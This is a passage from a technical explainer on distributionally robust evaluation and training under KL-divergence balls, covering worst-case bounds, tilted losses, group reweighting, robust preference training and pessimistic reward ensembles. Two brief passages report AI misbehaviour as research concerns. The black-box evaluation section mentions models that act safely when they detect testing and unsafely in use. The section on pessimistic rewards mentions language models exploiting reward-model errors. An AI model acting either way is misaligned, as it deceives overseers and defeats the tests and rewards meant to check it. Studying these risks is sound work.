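Yan and colleagues stress that a ball gives no guarantee when the true distribution lies outside it. The satisficing guarantee applies at every radius, but for a fixed model this advantage is mostly a matter of presentation, because anyone who can compute that guarantee can also compute the exact worst case at every radius. The guarantee is a straight line that touches the curve of exact worst cases at one radius, here about 0.1 nats, and lies above it elsewhere. Choosing the target therefore means choosing the radius at which the guarantee is exact.

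The difference matters when the target or radius determines which model to use. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares the two methods when the assumed size of the shift is wrong. Satisficing can do better if the assumed size is much too small. The ball-based method does better once the ball is large enough to contain the true distribution, but its advantage shrinks as the radius grows far beyond the true shift and the method becomes too cautious.

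### When part of the target is known

Often we have inputs from the new population but no labels. Amoukou and colleagues use such inputs to find the distribution closest to $P$ that matches known averages of the new data. In their experiments, they divide each feature, and the model's prediction, into ten ranges and match the share of data in each range. The solution is the tilt by input features mentioned earlier, and we find its coefficients by solving a convex problem with one variable per matched share. The estimated risk is the weighted average of the old losses.

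The result can be wrong even when the chosen averages match. Amoukou and colleagues give the example of a distribution split between −1 and 1 and another split between −2 and 2. Both have mean zero, but a classifier that changes its prediction at 1.5 treats them differently. Their error bound has two parts. The first is how much the disagreement between pairs of models differs between the reweighted data and the new data, and it is zero if the matched features can express every such disagreement. The second is the lowest combined error a single model can achieve on both distributions. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the second part can be large, and reweighting the inputs cannot remove it. Amoukou and colleagues report error estimates 30–70% better than those of the best existing methods, in about a tenth of the computing time.

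In the photograph example, suppose unlabelled data show that half of the new photographs were taken at night. The closest distribution with that share keeps the original error rates for day photographs and for night photographs, which gives an estimate of 8.75%. The real data may have changed more than this, so the estimate has no guarantee. By contrast, a worst-case bound has to cover every distribution within the radius that has half night photographs.

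We can also combine a known change in the share of night photographs with a limit on the total KL divergence. The change in share uses 0.223 nats. If we allow 0.25 nats in total, the remaining 0.027 nats can raise the error rates within the two groups, and the worst-case overall error rate is 15.7%. If we didn't know the share, the worst case at 0.25 nats would be 26.3%. Knowing the share lowers the bound, but we still have to choose the total.

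### Conditions that are rare in testing and common in use

All the methods above that use data need some evidence from outside the original test distribution. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows how large the error can be without it. Suppose some condition occurs in a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a share $\delta$ of inputs in use. A self-driving car, for example, may meet snow on very few test drives but on nearly every trip in a snowy region. Now take two models that behave identically except under this condition, where their expected losses differ by $L$. Their risks in use differ by $\delta L$, but a test of $m$ random inputs misses the condition entirely with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and then the results look the same for both models. Any estimate of the risk therefore has an expected absolute error of at least

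$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

for at least one of them.

Suppose a condition occurs in one of every 10,000 test inputs but in half of all inputs in use. With 1,000 tests and $L=1$, the error is at least 11 percentage points. About 30,000 random tests would give a 95% chance of including the condition at least once. The bound assumes random sampling from the test distribution, so it doesn't apply to a tester who suspects a problem with snow and looks for it. Srivastava is also concerned with AI models that behave safely when they detect that they are being tested and unsafely in use. With such models, the tester may not know which condition to look for.

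More tests would eventually show how the model behaves in snow, but not how often it snows where people use the car. The same test results are compatible with $\delta=\varepsilon$ and with $\delta=1$, so they can't determine the radius. If a condition makes up one in 10,000 test cases, the radius must be at least $\log 10{,}000\approx 9.2$ nats to allow for that condition making up all the data. At that radius, any classifier with an error rate of 0.01% or more has a worst-case error rate of 100%. A smaller radius can give a useful bound, but only by assuming that no condition this rare will come to make up all the data, and only knowledge of where and how people will use the model can support that assumption.

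## Training models against the worst-case distribution

So far we have fixed the model and varied only the data distribution. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), we choose the model to minimise the highest expected loss over a set of distributions. When that set is a KL ball, this is hardly more complicated than ordinary training, but it does not necessarily give a classifier with a lower worst-case error rate.

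### From a minimax problem to a weighted gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $\ell_\theta$ for its loss. Applying the dual formula to each model gives

$$\min_\theta\max_{D(Q\|P)\le\rho}E_Q[\ell_\theta]=\min_{\theta,\;\beta\ge0}\left\{\beta\rho+\beta\log E_P[e^{\ell_\theta/\beta}]\right\}.$$

The left side requires a search over distributions for every candidate model, while the right side is an ordinary minimisation with one extra variable, the temperature. Hu and Hong show that if the loss is convex in $\theta$, as in linear regression with squared error, the right side is jointly convex in $\theta$ and $\beta$. With training data, a sample average replaces $E_P$, and in the convex case the minimum and minimisers converge to the true ones as the sample grows. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so training may stop at a local minimum.

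For $n$ training points with losses $\ell_i$, differentiating the sample version with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta\;\beta\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\beta}=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\nabla_\theta\ell_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\beta}}.$$

Each point's gradient is weighted by $w_i$, its weight in the plug-in estimate, instead of the $1/n$ used in ordinary training, so each step depends mainly on the points where the model's loss is currently highest. The derivative with respect to $\beta$ is $\rho-\sum_i w_i\log(nw_i)$, the unused part of the budget. A gradient step therefore lowers $\beta$ when the weights use less than the budget and raises it when they use more. Normalising the weights within small random batches biases the gradient, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of averages.

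Consider an outcome that is "yes" in 10% of cases, with nothing to tell the cases apart. The model is then a single number $c$, the predicted probability of "yes". Its squared loss is $(1-c)^2$ for a "yes" and $c^2$ for a "no". Within 0.1 nats, the share of "yes" can rise to 25.7%, and training against the worst case moves the prediction to that value:

| Training | Prediction c | Expected squared loss under P | Worst-case expected squared loss, ρ = 0.1 |
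|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.216 |
| Against the worst case | 0.257 | 0.115 | 0.191 |

The worst case improves at the expense of the average under $P$.

### Tilted losses

Fixing the temperature in advance leaves the penalised problem. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, call it tilted empirical risk minimisation and study the objective

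$$\frac1\lambda\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda\ell_i}.$$

For positive $\lambda$ this is the entropic risk of the sample. Li and colleagues also allow negative $\lambda$, which gives high-loss points less weight. As $\lambda \to -\infty$, the objective approaches the smallest loss in the sample. In the example above, the prediction is 0.239 at $\lambda=2$, 0.1 at $\lambda=0$ (ordinary training) and 0.016 at $\lambda=-2$.

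"Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization" proves that for a family of losses that includes those of linear and logistic regression, raising $\lambda$ slightly above zero lowers the variance of the losses at the solution. In the example, the standard deviation of the loss under $P$ falls from 0.24 at $\lambda=0$ to 0.16 at $\lambda=2$. A positive tilt also preserves strong convexity, but when $\lambda$ is large, the objective's curvature grows in proportion to it, so gradient steps have to be smaller. In the paper's applications, training took no more than two to three times as long as ordinary training.

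For small $\lambda$, the tilted objective is approximately the mean loss plus $\lambda V/2$, where $V$ is the variance of the loss. Li and colleagues omit the factor of one half when they describe this expansion. If the radius $\rho$ is fixed and small instead, the small-radius expansion shows that the worst-case expected loss is approximately the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho V}$.

### Variance regularisation

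Why not penalise the standard deviation directly? A model with a low average training loss and a low variance is attractive, since a high variance makes the training average a less reliable guide to the expected loss. But the derivative of the penalised objective with respect to a single loss is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\ell_i}\left(\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho\hat V}\right)=\frac1n\left(1+\sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\sqrt{\hat V}}\right),$$

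where $\bar\ell$ and $\hat V$ are the sample mean and variance. This is negative for a point whose loss is far below average. At 0.1 nats, the threshold is 2.24 standard deviations below the mean. Training would then try to make the model worse on its easiest points, and the objective need not be convex even when every loss is.

The worst case over a divergence ball avoids this problem because it never gives a point negative weight. Duchi and Namkoong (2016) therefore use it as a convex substitute for the variance penalty in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. They prove faster convergence than ordinary training in some settings and report better test performance on several classification problems. Their radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the method guards against sampling error. The improvements are for new data from the same distribution, so they are not evidence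 of robustness to a shift.

### Why the error rate may not improve

The main theoretical objection to training against the worst case arises when classifiers are judged by their error rate, as they usually are. Hu and Hong's earlier result on rankings implies that the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case error rate over a KL ball. Hu, Niu and colleagues extend this to other $f$-divergences in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016).

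The result also applies to model selection. Choosing the regularisation strength by worst-case error rate selects the same value as choosing it by ordinary error rate, unless saturation produces a tie.

Training uses a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss, because the zero-one loss gives no useful gradient, but the objection still applies. Hu and colleagues consider a model that can represent any function and is trained with exact knowledge of $P$. They prove that for several losses, including the logistic, hinge, exponential and cross-entropy losses, training against the worst case has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier.

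In the squared-loss example, the predicted probability of "yes" rises from 0.1 as the radius grows, reaches 0.5 at 0.511 nats and stays there. A classifier that picks the likelier outcome therefore never switches to "yes", so the robust model is less confident but makes the same decisions.

For limited models and finite data, Hu and colleagues prove that every stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that rises faster where it is already high. For KL divergence at a fixed $\beta$, this steeper loss is $e^{\ell/\beta}$, because minimising the logarithm of its average is the same as minimising the average itself. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive for a correct prediction and grows with the model's confidence. At $\beta=1$, the steeper version of the logistic loss is $1+e^{-m}$, which is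 the exponential loss used in boosting, plus a constant. Both the logistic and the exponential loss are designed to find the classifier with the fewest errors under $P$.

A limited model generally gives different classifiers under the two losses, and either may do better after a particular shift. The theorem removes the general reason to expect a lower worst-case error rate from robust training, but it does not prove that robust training changes nothing. The objection doesn't apply when we care about the training loss itself, as in regression or probability forecasting. In the example, robust training did lower the worst-case squared loss.

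### Limiting the shift to groups or inputs

The equivalence depends on the freedom to reweight every data point separately. Hu and colleagues remove this freedom by dividing the data into groups and allowing only the groups' shares to change. Suppose only the share of night photographs can change, and compare the classifier from the earlier example with a second one that errs equally often by day and at night:

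| Classifier | Day error rate | Night error rate | Error rate under P | Worst case, any shift within 0.1 nats | Worst case, only the share of night photographs changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5% | 15% | 5.0% | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| B | 6% | 6% | 6.0% | 19.1% | 6.0% |

A is better under $P$ and over the full KL ball, but B is better when only the share can change. Within 0.1 nats, that share can rise from 20% to 39.5%. Training against this restricted worst case uses the same weight formula as before, but with each group's average loss in the exponent, so all points in a group receive the same weight.

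Hu and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with linear classifiers, cross-entropy loss and a radius of 0.5 nats, averaging over 50 random splits of the data. In the results below, each class is a group, and the worst case is the highest error rate when only the class shares change:

| Dataset | Error rate under P: ordinary training | Error rate under P: full KL ball | Error rate under P: groups | Worst case: ordinary training | Worst case: full KL ball | Worst case: groups |
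|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

Hu and colleagues made 12 comparisons, four of them with groups finer than the classes. In all 12, training against the full ball gave a higher ordinary error rate than ordinary training, though some differences were tiny. They conclude from the equivalence that training against the full ball also did poorly on the worst-case error rate over that ball. However, it achieved the lowest worst-case cross-entropy loss, which is what it minimises.

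The group method lowered the worst case over group shares in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but usually increased errors under $P$. The test favoured the method because the simulated shifts involved the same groups and radius as the training. A user has to know in advance which groups may change in size, and the method does not protect against changes within a group.

Another restriction is to allow only the distribution of inputs to change. The worst case then depends on each input's expected loss over its possible labels. A classifier that picks the most likely label for every input is optimal under all such shifts, so robust training again gives no improvement with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. If the model can't fit every input well, robust training can help by influencing which ones it fits. But most inputs occur only once in a training set, so estimating the expected loss at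 each input requires an assumption about how that loss varies between similar inputs.

More elaborate sets can also include distributions that give probability to data points that $P$ rules out. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, study decisions such as how much stock to order given the weather. Their set limits how far observations may move and includes a term that favours smooth distributions. It also requires that an observation's new input not depend on its old outcome, given the old input. In the penalised version, the worst case is a mixture of Gibbs distributions. Roughly, each observation is spread over nearby values, and the resulting distribution is then tilted towards values with high loss.

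### Mislabelled data

A data point may have a high loss because it belongs to a rare group that the model fits poorly, or because its label is wrong. The weight $e^{\ell_i/\beta}$ is the same in both cases.

Suppose 1% of the training labels are wrong, and a binary classifier gives the true label a probability of 99% on every point. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1/0.99)=0.01$ on a correctly labelled point and $\log(1/0.01)=4.6$ on a mislabelled one. At $\beta=1$, a mislabelled point has 99 times the weight of a correct one, so the mislabelled 1% gets half the total weight. A KL radius of 0.1 nats limits the mislabelled points to 8% of the weight, still eight times their share of the data. As the classifier improves, its loss on the wrong labels rises, so they have more influence on the next training step.

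Hu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to outliers may explain why training against the full ball did poorly in their experiments. They didn't test this explanation separately, though it fits their result on steeper losses. They also warn that in regression, where robust training can work as intended, users must take extra care that the dataset contains no outliers.

Li and colleagues propose a negative tilt when high losses are likely to be errors. In the earlier example, the prediction at $\lambda=-2$ is 0.016, almost as if the 10% of "yes" cases were absent. This is sensible if those cases are recording mistakes, but harmful if they are a real minority. The losses alone do not determine which sign the tilt should have, so someone has to choose it. Li and colleagues also tilt at two levels to handle noisy labels and imbalanced classes together. For example, a negative tilt within each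 class can reduce the influence of mislabelled points while a positive tilt across classes gives more weight to the class with the higher loss. They report that tilted training consistently outperformed ordinary training across their applications and was competitive with methods designed for each problem.

Two restrictions described earlier also reduce the damage from wrong labels. If the density ratio cannot exceed 3, the mislabelled 1% can receive at most 3% of the weight. If only group shares can change, 1% of wrong labels raises a group's average loss by 0.046 in the example, so a few errors can't dominate the weights. Wrong labels can still mislead the method if one group has many more of them than the others.

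### Tests on natural shifts

Simulated reweighting favours methods designed for reweighting, so natural shifts are a harder test. The TableShift benchmark has 15 classification tasks in areas like finance, education and health care, each with a shift between training and test data. Methods designed for robustness could narrow the gap between accuracy before and after the shift, but doing so lowered accuracy before the shift.

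Liu, Wang and colleagues built a similar testbed, WhyShift (2023), from five tabular datasets and tried about 86,000 model configurations. The most common shift was a change in the relation between inputs and labels. In a later version of the study, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the training settings mattered more than the choice of the set of distributions or its radius.

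Small accuracy gains in these comparisons don't show how closely the real shifts resembled tilted distributions. One can check this with labelled data from after the shift. Under a tilt, all points with the same loss become more or less common by the same factor. The shift towards night photographs fails this check because errors at night became more common and errors by day less common, although both have a loss of 1. In such a case, training against the tilted distribution prepares a model for the wrong change, even if the radius is large enough to include the real one.

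### Robust preference training for language models

Recent work applies the same formulas to language models, but methods differ in which distribution shifts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where an annotator has marked one response as better. Its loss is the logistic loss of a margin, which measures how much more the trained model favours the better response than the original model does. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) lists a robust version that minimises the worst-case loss when the distribution of preference data (prompts, responses and annotators' choices) can shift within a Wasserstein or KL ball.

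With a KL ball, the training step weights each pair by $e^{\ell_i/\beta}$. Suppose annotators compare one pair of responses many times and prefer the first in 70% of cases. A ball of radius 0.01 nats allows this share to fall to 63.4%, and the result on surrogate losses suggests that robust training fits the lower figure. The model still favours the first response, but less strongly. Mislabelled pairs tend to have high losses, so the weighting again increases the influence of labelling errors.

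### Reweighting parts of a response

In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) start from Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which trains a language model by reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each token (a word or part of a word). They divide each response into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, cutting where the model gave a low probability to the token it produced. The loss of a span is the average training loss of its tokens. The worst-case distribution in a KL ball around the current batch of spans then has the usual exponential weights.

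The shift therefore changes how much each part of the model's own responses counts and leaves the prompts the same. It is also small. At the chosen radius of 0.01 nats, a span whose loss is one standard deviation above average gets about 15% more weight than an average span. A second version uses a χ² ball of radius 0.1 and replaces the worst case with the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which can give the easiest spans negative weight, as described above.

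They tested an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on three programming benchmarks:

| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 87.80% | 60.60% | 37.84% |
| RTO with KL reweighting | 85.37% | 70.20% | 40.54% |
| RTO with χ² reweighting | 88.41% | 69.00% | 39.96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.76% | 69.40% | 40.54% |
| DPO | 78.05% | 70.60% | 24.13% |

KL reweighting scored 9.6 percentage points higher than RTO on MBPP and 2.7 higher on LiveCodeBench, but 2.4 lower on HumanEval, a difference of four problems out of 164. Plain supervised fine-tuning, which does not train against a worst case, matched KL reweighting on LiveCodeBench and came within a point of it on the other two benchmarks. KL reweighting's lead over RTO on MBPP may therefore be due more to RTO doing poorly there than to an advantage of the KL ball.

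In the mathematics experiments, which used a different model, Llama3-8B, the two robust versions scored up to 5.5 points higher than RTO on five benchmarks, including 4.4 points higher on MATH-500's competition-style problems. One benchmark used school problems translated into Spanish, and another changed the prompt format. Any gain under these shifts suggests wider robustness, but the KL bound does not cover them because the KL ball contains only reweightings of the training spans. Training on the mathematics tasks took 17% longer with KL reweighting than with RTO alone.

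Some reported gains are hard to interpret. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, searches for prompts that work well under the worst weighting of the evaluation data. The abstract reports a gain of 25–30 points on rewriting text in a formal style, but the results section reports 5 points. Over all 32 tasks, average accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.6%, with 18 tasks improving and 6 getting worse. Li describes the set of distributions as a KL ball, but the implementation uses a Wasserstein ball, so the experiment is not evidence for KL-robust training.

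### Pessimistic rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model. One remedy is to train several reward models and give a response less credit when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a rule from a KL penalty. They keep the prompt and the response fixed and treat the reward $r$ as uncertain, with a distribution $p$ given, for example, by the scores of the reward models. The worst case tilts $p$ towards low rewards, and the penalised value is

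$$\tilde r=\min_Q\{E_Q[r]+\beta D(Q\|p)\}=-\beta\log E_p[e^{-r/\beta}].$$

This is the entropic risk with the signs reversed. Several rules already in use are special cases or approximations of it. It approaches the average of the scores as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ approaches zero. For a Gaussian reward with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

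Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at −1. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64:

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At $\beta=1$, a response that all ten models score at 0.3 would rank above this one, although its average score is half as high. At $\beta=0.1$, the Gaussian formula gives a reward far below −1, the lowest score from any model. No reweighting of the ten scores can produce an average that low.

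Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate much beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. In small samples, the exact formula is also biased towards rewards that are not pessimistic enough. It can be infinitely pessimistic if very low rewards are too likely under $p$, so the lower tail matters here, unlike in the earlier result on reward errors, which concerned the upper tail.

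The pessimism is an assumption that does not follow from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian rule, which treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal and averages over the uncertain reward. The resulting reward, $\beta\log E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, is 0.81 at $\beta=1$ in the example, so disagreement now raises the reward above the average. They use the same $\beta$ for both this tilt and the usual penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original, but note that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal.

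The paper is theoretical and does not test whether the exact formula improves training. It cites earlier experiments in which pessimistic rules reduced exploitation of reward errors, and others in which taking the lowest score did worse than averaging when the reward models were few or similar. Similar models can share an error. If all ten give a response similar, inflated scores, the penalty is close to zero, because a tilt can only reweight the scores the models give.
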